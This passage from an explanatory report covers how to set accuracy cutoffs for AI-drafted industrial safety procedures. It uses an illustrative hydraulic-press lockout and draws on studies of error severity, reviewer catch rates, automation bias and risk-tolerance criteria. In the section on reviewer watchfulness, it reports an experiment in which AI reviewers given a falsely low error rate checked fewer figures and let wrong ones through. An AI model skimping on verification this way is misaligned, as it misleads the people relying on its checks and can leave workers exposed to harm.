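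Clegg and colleagues call their coverage measure a "Jacquard Index", presumably meaning the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items two lists share by the number of distinct items across both. But their formula divides the number of matched items by the number of items on the specialist's list, which is recall. The two measures can differ greatly. The earlier draft for the press, with 18 of the 20 required items and six wrong or misplaced statements, has a recall of 0.90 but a Jaccard index of 18 ÷ 26, or 0.69.

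The researchers built the scheme to find out what evidence would justify trusting it, and they have serious doubts. They report no figures on how often it caught errors. When they asked the model how it calculated coverage, it gave a clear formula, but the prompt it had written for the adjudicator left that formula out. They couldn't tell whether the adjudicator did the arithmetic or merely produced a plausible number. They also couldn't be sure that it would recognise every synonym for the same measurement. The prompt included an instruction to "penalise" inaccuracies when scoring correctness, but didn't specify by how much.

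They also question whether specificity belongs in the score. An anaesthetist who reads "low oxygen" knows what to do without the exact figure, so a lower mark for vagueness may only cause an unnecessary review. More generally, they want evidence for each weight and an argument that a good score on one part can't hide a failure on a more important one.

The caps can also miss errors. If the anaesthetist and specialist agents both overlook the bleomycin, their briefs agree and the cap never applies. An incomplete reference procedure for the press would have the same effect. Clegg and colleagues got more consistent briefs when they kept the list of gates very short, and they cut the kidney specialist's list to two entries. But a hazard removed from the list to improve consistency no longer triggers a cap.

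### Grading errors by harm

All these rules require someone to decide which errors are severe. Researchers have seldom done this for AI summaries of medical records. *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, a review of the field, found that only six of the studies it covered (20%) analysed failures, and only one examined risks to patients.

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger exercise. GPT-4 wrote notes from transcripts of mock consultations with family doctors, under 18 set-ups of 25 transcripts each. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript, and every sentence of the transcript against the note. They graded an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. A senior clinician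 resolved disagreements.

| Error | Sentences checked | Sentences with the error | Graded major |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (content the transcript doesn't support) | 12,999 in notes | 191 (1.47%) | 84 (44%) |
| Omission of relevant content | 49,590 in transcripts | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 (16.7%) |

Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to cause harm, which is true of individual errors. But omissions were so much more common that the notes contained more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. An organisation that set its priorities by the percentage of each error type that was major would focus on hallucinations, despite the larger number of major omissions.

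The overall rates pool results from good and bad set-ups, so they don't describe any particular tool. In one series of changes to the instructions, major omissions fell from 61 to none over 25 notes. When the researchers instead had GPT-4 extract a list of facts before writing the note, major omissions rose from 24 to 47 and major hallucinations from 4 to 25. The model dates from 2023, and the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose product used some of the prompts they tested. Their totals also don't show how many notes contained at least one major error, which is the closest figure to a critical-miss rate.

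For major errors, a second grading combines the likelihood of an error with the harm it could do. "Major" harm includes the death of one patient, while "catastrophic" harm requires death or permanent, life-changing harm to several. An error that led to one worker being crushed would therefore not reach the top grade. The lowest likelihood grade covers anything below 1%. At a site with 400 presses, a fault in 0.9% of drafts would count as negligible or nearly so, although three or four presses would have it.

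In *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*, Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues (2026) adapted failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA), an engineering method in which analysts list the ways something can fail and rate each for how often it occurs, how severe it is and how easily someone would detect it. Eight experts drew up 14 failure modes for AI-written clinical summaries, with a five-point scale for each rating. Reviewers then applied them to 36 discharge summaries that GPT-OSS 120B wrote from the records of four patients at Geneva University Hospitals.

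Agreement between reviewers improved from the first round to the second, reaching "moderate-to-substantial" for identifying failures and "good" for rating severity and detectability. The reviewers also gave the method 79.2 out of 100 for usability, but that doesn't show that its ratings are correct. The study included only four patients, so it is better evidence that reviewers can learn to apply the scales consistently than that the scales cover every important failure.

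Adding a detectability rating is useful for lockout procedures because a wrong pressure value is visible on the page, but a reader will notice a missing ram block only by knowing that it should be there. However, many users of FMECA multiply the ratings for severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection into a single priority number, which again allows low ratings to offset a high severity. For example, a missing ram block rated 5, 1 and 2 would score 10, while a missing contact name rated 1, 5 and 3 would score 15 and come first. A site that multiplies the ratings needs a separate rule for any error with the highest severity.

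### Danger weights in a test on dangerous goods

The international code for shipping dangerous goods includes rules on where on the vessel a substance may go (stowage) and what crews must keep it away from (segregation). Thomas, Shum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance*, tested 13 models on 1,678 questions about this code. Two experts rated the danger of each of the 20 topics in the training material from 1 to 10, and the researchers used these ratings as weights.

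On the multiple-choice questions, stowage and segregation on board ship were among the hardest topics. The models averaged about 49% to 50% on each, compared with 82% to 85% on the easiest topics. The experts had rated both stowage and segregation 9 out of 10 for danger. But a high danger rating did not always mean a low score, since classification procedures got a 10 and were among the easiest topics.

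The danger weights did little to reveal these weaknesses. The researchers spread the weight over 20 topics, so stowage and on-board segregation together made up only 12% of the multiple-choice score. A model that got 50% on those two topics and 95% on the rest would score 89.5%. With equal weights it would score 90.5%, so the experts' ratings would lower its total by only one point.

Another part of the test, on looking up entries in the code's list of substances, had the opposite problem. The experts rated the four stowage and segregation fields only 1 or 2, so a model could get every question on those fields wrong and lose just 9 points out of 100. The models' average scores on these fields were among their lowest, between 18% and 40%.

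At its highest reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 75.5% on the multiple-choice questions, just above the 75% pass mark for human trainees. It scored 82.3% on the questions relevant to people who pack cargo, but 70.8% on those for ship loaders and 73.5% on those for ship operators. If the pass mark had applied to each role separately, the model would have failed for loaders and operators, the two jobs closest to the stowed cargo. Thomas and colleagues reject a composite score as a basis for deployment and recommend judging each task separately. They ran the tests in April and May 2026, so newer models may do better, but the weights will affect a composite score in the same way.

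### Arbitrary weights, context and disagreement

Institutions that grade translations choose quite different weights for errors. MQM's defaults for minor, major and critical errors are 1, 5 and 25. The European Parliament's Directorate-General for Translation uses 50, 150 and 1,500 in its *Calculation of Quality Mark* (2024), a ratio of 1 to 3 to 30. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) compared how stable rankings were under four sets of weights. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the most stable set (1, 5 and 10) reached a correlation of 0.27 and the other three about 0.05. These low correlations suggest that the order of the translations depended heavily on the weights.

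A plain average doesn't solve this, because it gives the revision date and the accumulator equal weight. A better response is to check whether the decision changes over a reasonable range of weights. If a critical item for the press counts 10, 25 or 30 times as much as another item, the draft without the accumulator step scores 84.6%, 82.1% or 81.8%. It fails a 90% cutoff every time, so the choice of weight hardly matters. With a cutoff of 83%, it would pass at the first weight and fail at the other two, so nobody should rely on the result. Estimates of the cost of each kind of harm can give weights a firmer basis than convention. A veto needs no weights, but it still requires deciding which errors are critical.

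Context makes that boundary hard to draw. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), a large study of translation quality, left out the critical level because its definition often depends on the situation. Clegg and colleagues make a similar point, that the same type of error can be trivial in one place and dangerous in another. Even the revision date could matter if the site has replaced the press's hydraulic system, because the worker might see from the date that the procedure is older than the new system.

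By the definition of a critical item, a missing date is not critical, because it can't hurt anyone unless the procedure is also out of date. A missing accumulator step is critical because it can injure someone by itself. For other items, the site can write the context into the rule, as the York quality gates do. For example, "Bleed the accumulator" is critical on every machine that has an accumulator and irrelevant on the rest. Writing these rules takes more work than making one list for all presses, but experts can do it before any draft exists.

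Even experts who share the same context disagree about severity. Lommel and colleagues report that trained linguists differ on where an error begins and ends, what type it is and how serious it is. They attribute this to the ambiguity of language rather than to poor training, and they find that agreement improves on larger samples. That improvement helps little with a veto, which can depend on a single judgement about a single sentence. A disputed grade that would change an average only slightly can reverse the decision under a veto.

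Concrete definitions seem to help graders agree. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) had three AI judges grade the risks in 1,200 medical answers and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha was 0.71 for the severity of dosage problems, which the judges could recognise from explicit wording, but 0.19 for high-alert medication, which required clinical judgement. The judges were language models rather than human experts, but the result fits the improvement that Bednarczyk and colleagues saw after reviewers practised with defined scales.

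For a lockout procedure, the site can remove much of the disagreement by grading the items in advance. Its experts decide once whether the accumulator step is critical and record the answer. The grader then checks only whether each draft contains the step and states it correctly. Unexpected additions still have to be judged for severity as they appear. The site can have two raters do this and a third person settle disputes, as Asgari and colleagues did.

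If the experts still can't agree on an item, the cautious choice is to call it critical, but this can cause more false fails. If each item is correct in 99% of drafts, independently of the others, extending the veto from five items to ten raises the share of drafts it stops from 4.9% to 9.6%. If errors in the five extra items are not dangerous, all the additional stops are false fails.

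## How many errors in AI drafts do human reviewers catch?

A draft that omits the ram block injures nobody if the technician or the reviewer notices and adds it. The danger to workers therefore depends on two rates:

critical errors in use = critical errors in drafts × (1 − reviewer catch rate)

The reviewer catch rate is the share of errors that reviewers find and correct. Suppose again that 12 of the drafts for 400 presses (3%) each contain one critical error when they go to review, and that the site wants at most one signed procedure in 1,000 to contain such an error. All figures for the press are illustrative.

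| Reviewer catch rate (illustrative) | Faulty procedures that reach workers, out of 400 | Critical-miss rate the site could accept in drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 0.2% |
| 70% | 3.6 | 0.33% |
| 95% | 0.6 | 2% |

If a site sets its accuracy threshold assuming that reviewers catch 95% of critical errors, but they catch only 50%, workers will get ten times as many dangerous procedures as the site planned for.

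A second check may help less than expected because the technician and the reviewer read the same text, often with the same drawing beside it, and may well miss the same errors. If each catches 70% of errors, 9% get past both when their misses are independent, but 30% do when the reviewer misses everything the technician missed.

### Experiments with professionals

In 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and send. Four of the drafts contained an error. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them: a mistake in a drug's name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a reply that missed signs of a possible blood clot, and one that mistook a child's diabetic emergency for a stomach bug.

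PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* tested 20 doctors on four faulty AI drafts. The average doctor missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only one doctor corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft without any edits, yet 90% said afterwards that they trusted the AI's performance. If reviewers missed the same share of the 12 faulty press drafts, 8 would reach workers.

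The experiment was small, and no real patient was at risk. Other studies have found higher catch rates on different tasks. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) collects several of these studies, and *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, reports another.

| Reviewers and material | Errors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 doctors, AI replies to patients (Biro and colleagues) | False statements and omissions | About 33% caught |
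| Clinicians comparing AI summaries with the source (Bedi and colleagues) | Omissions | 50.4% caught |
| 12 radiologists (Shen and colleagues) | Missing words | 61.8% caught on average, from 42% to 92% |
| Human review of notes made by speech recognition | Clinically significant errors | Rate fell from 63.6% to 7.8% |

The last row is an 88% reduction. Speech recognition tends to produce misheard words, which often look wrong on the page, and the radiologists could also detect the missing words from the text alone. The clinicians in Bedi's study had to compare two documents, but they knew they were looking for missing content, so Fox and colleagues treat 50.4% as an optimistic upper bound. The studies differ in too many other ways to show how much of the variation comes from the type of error.

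None of these reviewers was checking an industrial procedure. A technician has some advantages over a doctor answering messages. The press has a limited number of energy sources, which the technician can inspect, while the doctor has to recognise an illness from a few sentences. A site may also review one procedure in a day rather than 18 in a sitting. But the doctors had evidence of the child's illness in the message itself. A reviewer with an outdated hydraulic drawing has no such clue about a missing valve, and may never have worked on that press. The percentages don't carry over to lockout, but they make it unwise to assume a 95% catch rate without measuring it.

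### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), it leads people to follow incorrect advice and to overlook problems that the system did not point out. With a draft for the press, a reviewer might accept a wrong pressure value or fail to notice that the accumulator step is missing. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, in which they attributed such lapses to how people divide limited attention between tasks.

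Two experiments from 2026 measured how often experts gave up a correct judgement after seeing wrong AI advice, and their results were very different. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated whether more than 25% of the cells in a sample were tumour cells, first alone and then with AI advice. They abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The 560 include cases where the advice was right, so 7% understates how often wrong advice led them to do this. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates worse.

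*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) measured how often doctors kept a correct answer after an AI gave them a wrong one. The 46 doctors answered questions alone and then with an AI answer that cited sources. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the AI was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors kept their correct answer in 92% of cases if they judged that no cited source supported the AI's answer, but in only 35% if they judged that at least one did. The citations may not have caused the whole difference, because doctors who already found the answer convincing may have been readier to see support for it. Even so, a site shouldn't assume that reviewers will read a draft more critically if it has a reference after every step. The references also won't show reviewers that a step is missing, because each one supports only the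 step it follows.

### Why omissions are hard to see

A reviewer can question a wrong pressure because the number is on the page, but has to think of a ram block to notice that the draft omitted it. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) makes this argument about lists of acceptable answers, and *From Process to Evidence* (2026) applies it to legal drafting, where finding a missing authority requires redoing the research that the tool was supposed to do.

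The argument is convincing, but the evidence for it is stronger for AI reviewers than for people. Fox and colleagues gave AI judges pairs of clinical notes that differed by one error. When the error was an addition or alteration, the judges scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. For omissions, the figure was 50% to 63%, where 50% is chance. But the doctors in Biro's experiment caught omissions about as often as false statements, at a quarter to a third of each. That experiment included only four errors, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. It also didn't test the harder case, in which the reviewer has no document that mentions the missing item.

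Omissions may be the main fault of newer models. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* summarises a 2026 study by Grolleau and colleagues in which 2 of 100 AI clinical summaries contained invented content and 25 had omissions. Counts vary with the method. Earlier audits of AI clinical notes attribute 54% to 86% of errors to omission, but Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, put the share at 23.1% after setting aside the less important suspected errors and having two AI models try to refute the rest. A catch rate averaged over all errors will therefore depend on the mix of error types, so a site needs a separate catch rate for omitted critical items.

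### Do better drafts make reviewers less watchful?

Biro and colleagues suggested that the doctors' attention may have faded because most of the drafts were sound. If so, a tool with a higher accuracy score may not lead to fewer errors in use. Suppose the share of the press tool's drafts with a critical error falls from 3% to 1.5%. If reviewers caught 70% of the dangerous drafts before the improvement, 0.9% of signed procedures were dangerous. If they catch only 40% afterward, the figure is still 0.9%, and if they catch fewer than that, workers are at greater risk than before.

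Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, built a mathematical model of this effect. The longer a reviewer checks, the likelier they are to find an error, but each extra minute adds less:

chance of finding an error = 1 − e^(−V ÷ κ)

Here V is the time spent checking and κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. The reviewer chooses V to minimise the total of their own time and the time it costs to deal with errors that slip through. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, correcting an error during review takes 10 minutes, and an error that slips through costs 600. The formulas then give these results for a reviewer who knows the true error rate:

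| Drafts with an error | Checking time | Catch rate | Errors in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 72% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0.5% |

As the error rate in drafts falls from 10% to 1%, the reviewer saves time but the work becomes no safer. The procedures in use contain fewer errors only when drafts are so good that checking them is no longer worth the effort.

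These reviewers are behaving sensibly, given the costs, but reviewers who trust the tool too much do worse. If 3% of drafts contain an error but the reviewer believes only 0.3% do, the model predicts that the reviewer will check nothing and all 3% will get through. That is more than three times the share that gets through when 10% of drafts contain an error and the reviewer knows it.

The model's results depend especially on the weight assigned to a missed error. If that weight were a hundred times as large, the reviewer would spend 29 minutes on a draft with a 3% chance of error, and only about 0.008% of signed procedures would contain an error. Preventing a death under the ram surely justifies that time, but the reviewer has to give the danger that much weight while a supervisor is waiting for the signature.

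Lijo tested the prediction about over-trust on AI reviewers, which were asked to check nine figures in each brief against company filings. When Lijo gave them an error rate ten times lower than the true one, they checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when they knew the true rate. The experiment used one AI model and doesn't establish how people behave. Biro's experiment can't show whether people's attention fades as errors become rare, because every doctor saw the same share of faulty drafts, 4 in 18. That is far higher than in the press example, so if attention does fade, reviewers at a real site could do worse than those doctors. The prediction is plausible enough that a site should measure the catch rate again after each major improvement to the tool.

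### Review in practice

TRADESAFE, a US supplier of lockout devices and other safety equipment, surveyed 514 US workers in manufacturing, construction, warehousing, logistics and the skilled trades in September 2026. Human Resources Director's *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (2026) reports that 399 of them knew something about how their employer produces safety documents. Of those, 51% said their employer uses generative AI to help write the documents.

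Only 49% of respondents said that someone independently reviews the AI output before use. The share was 74% among company leaders, 52% among supervisors, 36% among frontline workers and 23% among safety professionals. Some respondents may not have known about a review, or may have understood "independent" differently. But the low figure among safety professionals is worrying because they are the most likely to carry out such reviews.

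According to Human Resources Director, 36% of workers said they had personally come across an AI-written safety document that was out of date, vague or missing a step for dealing with a hazard. EHS Today's *Is AI Causing Safety Errors?* (2026) also lists incorrect information. The figure therefore counts a vague sentence the same as a missing safety step. It also includes errors that a reviewer saw and corrected, so it is not the share of workers who received a faulty procedure. One in five reported an adverse outcome linked to such an error, most often a near miss (11%), while 3% reported a serious injury. Several workers may have described the same event, and nobody appears to have checked whether AI contributed to these outcomes. The survey is useful evidence that errors and gaps in review are common, but without a count of documents it can't be used to calculate the share of errors that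 reviewers catch.

In a randomised scenario in the same survey, 56% of respondents blamed company leadership or the safety department when an unreviewed AI draft led to a serious injury, compared with 39% when someone had reviewed the draft. Only 18% of workers said their workplace had a formal policy on who is accountable for errors in AI-assisted safety content.

Purolea, the Michigan drug manufacturer, had no effective review. The AI's advice omitted process validation, and the owner didn't know enough to notice, so the firm skipped that step. FDA inspectors caught the omission because they compared the firm's practice with the regulations rather than with the AI's output. Manufacturing Chemist reports that the FDA letter is believed to be the agency's first enforcement action to name AI misuse as a manufacturing deficiency. The FDA also found insects in the plant and ingredients that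 the firm had not tested properly, so the case is weak evidence of how reviewers at a competent firm would perform.

In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (2026), Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues used a Microsoft tool based on GPT-4o to draft the opening chapter of a safety analysis for a reactor test facility. Nuclear safety analysts at Idaho National Laboratory reviewed the draft and found descriptions of boric acid control and emergency core cooling, which belong to other kinds of reactor, and a power of 600 megawatts, although the facility can host reactors of at most 20. They also noted that critical information about the facility was missing, partly because the source documents didn't contain it. The analysts still considered the draft a useful start and estimated that it would halve the time needed to write the document.

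This is good evidence that experts can find serious faults in an industrial safety draft, but not of how many they miss, because nobody had planted errors or listed all the faults. The 50% saving was also an estimate, and the time needed to find every remaining error could reduce it.

In a separate comparison, Sinha Roy and colleagues had three AI models write one section of the chapter and checked the results against the design documents. The GPT-4o tool gave the building's leak limit as 10,500 cubic centimetres per second instead of 5,500. GPT-5.2 gave the correct limit and scored 5 out of 5 for factual correctness, but did not mention the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency. A reviewer who checked each of its statements against the sources would not have found this omission.

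### Ways to catch more errors

With a checklist of the press's five critical items, the reviewer has to point to the line in the draft that covers each one, instead of answering the open question "Is anything missing?" Fox and colleagues found that a similar change helps AI judges. The best judge that only looked for problems flagged 8.3% of the notes that had an omission, while one that first listed the facts and then looked for each flagged 36.9%, with about the same rate of false alarms. That is still a poor catch rate, and people may not benefit as much.

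In *CARE* (2026), Bedi and colleagues gave three clinicians AI summaries that were randomly assigned to come with or without automatic flags for possible omissions. All three highlighted more genuine omissions themselves when they had the flags. But the flags covered only 56.7% of the omissions, so a reviewer who looked only at flagged passages would have missed the rest. A checklist for the press has the same limit, because the reviewer will not look for the second pump if the experts forgot to list it.

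An independent second draft can reveal items that nobody put on the list. A technician could write down the press's energy sources and the steps to control them before opening the AI draft, then compare the two. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that people rely less on an AI's recommendation if they have to decide before seeing it. *VADE* (2026), which describes a system for building AI tasks from professional documents, reports that an inspector who could see the existing analysis found only 57% of the defects revealed by working out the answer afresh. Many of the analyses whose defects the inspector missed were consistent and read well, but the evidence also supported a different answer. The comparison favours fresh analysis because it includes only the defects that fresh analysis found.

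Writing a full second draft by hand would use up most of the time the AI saved, so the site might do it only for the critical items. A second AI draft takes less time but may have the same gaps as the first. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions.

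A site can also measure its own catch rate by planting errors. The safety manager removes a critical item from some drafts, sends them through ordinary review and counts how many of the removed items the reviewers restore. Removing an item completely is difficult. When Fox and colleagues tried to delete facts from clinical notes, 44% of their attempts failed their checks, mostly because some trace of the fact remained or the note no longer read naturally. In a press procedure, for example, a deleted ram block might still appear in the list of tools. The manager also needs a register of every altered draft, so that none can reach the machine. Reviewers who know about the test may be more careful than usual, which inflates the measured rate but could also keep them alert. If the site gives some drafts a lighter review, it needs to measure the catch rate for that review separately.

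All of these checks can fail if the drawings are wrong, so someone who knows the equipment also has to take the procedure to the press. A technician who starts at the machine and traces every pipe, cable and raised part back to the point that controls it may find the pump that is missing from both the drawing and the draft. Following the draft step by step would lead only to the valves it mentions. Nobody should rely on the unapproved draft for protection during this walk-through. Trying to start the press is not enough to confirm the isolation, because a press with its power locked off won't start even if the accumulator is charged and nothing is holding up the ram.

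## How can the harm from errors be turned into a cutoff?

A site that knows how often its AI drafts contain critical errors, and how many of those errors reviewers catch, still has to decide what rate is too high. It can compare the loss from a faulty draft with the benefit of a sound one, or it can decide how many injuries a year it would tolerate and calculate backwards from that number. Both methods give a limit on the critical-miss rate, which the site then has to convert into a score.

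All figures for the press are again illustrative. The site has 400 presses, and workers open each one 25 times a year, so they use a lockout procedure 10,000 times a year. Reviewers miss 30% of critical errors. Workers following a faulty procedure miss the fault half the time, and one in ten of those uses causes a serious injury.

### Weighing expected costs

Let p be the probability that a draft contains a critical error. B is the benefit of releasing a sound draft and L is the net loss from releasing a faulty one, both compared with holding the draft back. The average gain from releasing a draft is:

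(1 − p) × B − p × L

Release makes sense if this is above zero, so (1 − p) × B has to be greater than p × L. Adding p × B to both sides gives B > p × (B + L), and therefore:

release if p < B ÷ (B + L)

If L is a thousand times B, the cutoff is 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.1%.

A ratio of that size is easy to reach. Suppose a sound draft saves $400 of a technician's time. A faulty draft has a 30% chance of getting past review, and workers then use it 25 times in the first year, so it leads on average to 0.3 × 25 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.375 serious injuries. If the site values a serious injury at $1 million, L is $375,000, or about 940 times B, and the cutoff is 0.11%. This is only the break-even point, where the harm from faulty drafts cancels all the savings from sound ones.

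The rule comes from medicine. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* traces the idea to a 1975 article by Pauker and Kassirer, who wanted to know how sure a doctor should be of a diagnosis before treating. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give their answer as a threshold probability of disease:

1 ÷ (1 + net benefit of treating a sick patient ÷ net harm of treating a healthy one)

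For a draft, a critical error corresponds to the disease, and holding the draft back corresponds to the treatment. Holding back a faulty draft avoids the loss L, and holding back a sound one forfeits the benefit B. The threshold becomes 1 ÷ (1 + L ÷ B), or B ÷ (B + L). In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added the option of a further test. The doctor then has two thresholds and tests only when the probability of disease lies between them.

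Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the same kind of rule for programs that sort cases into two classes. The program should choose the class with the lowest expected cost, even if the other class is more probable. Elkan's example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns it 2%. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 in customer annoyance, and refusing a fraudulent one brings a $20 benefit. With these values, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above 15.5%, but a $10,000 payment if it is above 2.1%. Similarly, a site needs a stricter cutoff for a press that can crush someone than for a machine that can only bruise a finger.

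Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. If the site counts the $400 both as a gain from releasing a sound draft and as a loss from holding it back, B doubles and the cutoff becomes almost twice as lenient. The baseline for L needs the same care, because the procedure a technician would otherwise write by hand can also contain errors.

Djulbegovic and colleagues point out another kind of double counting, in which the same outcome affects both the probability and the value placed on the result. For the press, the danger is counting the effect of review twice. The $375,000 already includes the 70% chance that reviewers catch the error, so the 0.11% cutoff applies to drafts before review. Applying it to signed procedures instead would allow more than three times as many faulty drafts.

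### Working backwards from tolerable harm

The other method needs no price for an injury. The expected number of serious injuries a year is:

uses per year × critical-miss rate × share missed by reviewers × share missed by workers × chance of injury

At this site, the expected number of serious injuries a year is 150 times the critical-miss rate (10,000 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 150). If the site's limit is 0.01 serious injuries a year, or one in a century, the critical-miss rate can be at most 0.01 ÷ 150, which is about 0.0067%, or one draft in 15,000. A tool with a critical error in 3% of its drafts, the rate used earlier for this site, would cause 4.5 serious injuries a year. At the 0.11% break-even rate, there would be about one every six years.

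Doubling any of the four inputs halves the allowed error rate, so the same proportional change in any of them has the same effect, but some could be further off than others.

| Input (illustrative) | Value used | Plausible range | Allowed critical-miss rate over that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses per year | 10,000 | 5,000 to 20,000 | 0.013% to 0.0033% |
| Critical errors missed by reviewers | 30% | 5% to 67% | 0.04% to 0.0030% |
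| Faults missed by workers | 50% | 25% to 100% | 0.013% to 0.0033% |
| Chance that an unnoticed fault causes serious injury | 10% | 1% to 50% | 0.067% to 0.0013% |
| Tolerable serious injuries per year | 0.01 | 0.001 to 0.1 | 0.00067% to 0.067% |

The tolerable number of injuries has the largest effect and can change the cutoff a hundredfold. It is a value judgement, so measurement can't settle it. Among the factual inputs, the chance of injury has the widest range, with the highest value 50 times the lowest. The reviewers' miss rate has the next widest.

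The calculation also assumes that reviewers and workers miss faults independently. If they tend to miss the same ones, as two reviewers may, the workers' miss rate for faults that get past review rises towards 100%.

The limit of 0.01 injuries is an average over many sites. At a critical-miss rate of 0.0067%, about one site in 125 would have a faulty signed procedure for at least one of its 400 presses. Workers at that site would use the procedure 25 times a year, and the formula gives an expected 1.25 serious injuries there. The true figure should be lower if the first worker who notices the fault reports it and someone corrects it, so a quick way to report faults is worth having even when the average is very low.

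### Where tolerable levels come from

The UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), divides risks into three regions in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). A risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year is unacceptable for almost any group of workers, whatever the benefits. For members of the public who have a risk imposed on them, the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year. HSE regards a risk below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. In between, people may tolerate a risk for its benefits, provided it is as low as reasonably practicable.

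These limits apply to one person's risk of death, so the site has to convert them. Suppose 50 workers share the 10,000 uses equally and one serious injury in five is fatal.

| Yearly risk of death per worker | Serious injuries per year at the site (illustrative) | Allowed critical-miss rate (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.17% |
| 1 in 25,000 | 0.01 | 0.0067% |
| 1 in a million | 0.00025 | 0.00017% |

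Allowing one injury in a century gives each worker a 1 in 25,000 chance of dying each year because of a faulty AI draft. That is nearly as high as the risk of death from all causes at work in British construction, which HSE put at 1 in 21,438 in 1999/2000. Chemical Industry Journal's *Risk and Tolerability Criteria* defines individual risk as the total risk to one person from every hazard on a site. Faulty drafts can therefore account for only a small part of any limit on individual risk, because the same workers also face forklifts, falls and electric shocks.

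The upper limit is also a poor target because it "rarely" constrains industries, according to HSE. It was derived for the activities that are hardest to control, and most industries do much better. HSE also calls the figures guidelines rather than rigid benchmarks. They are UK policy and don't bind a site in another country, but they are a more defensible starting point than a number chosen because the tool can meet it.

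An employer that meets a limit must still reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE's test for this comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 court case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. An employer can reject a safety measure only if the money, time and trouble it takes are grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, and being short of money is not a valid reason. HSE's guidance for inspectors gives no fixed ratio for "grossly disproportionate", but the ratio can be higher where the risk is greater.

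Suppose a second check of the five critical items would cost the site $8,000 a year and halve the expected injuries, from 0.01 to 0.005 a year. If an injury is valued at $1 million, the check is worth $5,000 a year. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it, but under ALARP the site should probably do the check, because a cost of 1.6 times the benefit is hard to call grossly disproportionate.

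HSE's inspectors usually compare an employer's precautions with established good practice instead of calculating risks. AI drafting has little established practice, so a calculation is more useful for it than for the press itself. But a calculation can't replace a standard precaution. HSE expects a machine guard to be in place however short the period of use, and the same reasoning applies to the block under the ram.

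Great Britain's rules on asbestos also combine a fixed limit with ALARP. In December 2025, HSE (2025) concluded that lowering the limit alone was unlikely to improve health much, and that training, competence, site discipline and enforcement had more influence on exposure. A stricter cutoff for drafts could likewise achieve less than better review. HSE said in June 2025 that it was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change the principles of its risk framework.

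### Why hardware levels don't transfer to text

Engineers who design automatic safety equipment often take their targets from IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems that defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a safety function that rarely has to act, such as a valve that closes in an emergency, SIL 1 means it fails between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 times when needed. SIL 4, the highest, means between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. A critical-miss rate of one draft in 15,000 falls within the SIL 4 range, so a supplier might be tempted to advertise a "SIL 4" drafting tool.

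That label would be wrong. *Concepts and Requirements*, a set of university slides on the standard by Lundteigen and Rausand, relates the SIL figures to random hardware failures. Engineers can estimate how often a valve wears out from many similar valves, but text does not wear out. If the signed procedure leaves out the ram block, it is missing every time anyone opens the press. A second valve can prevent an accident when the first one sticks, but a second copy of the procedure has the same gap.

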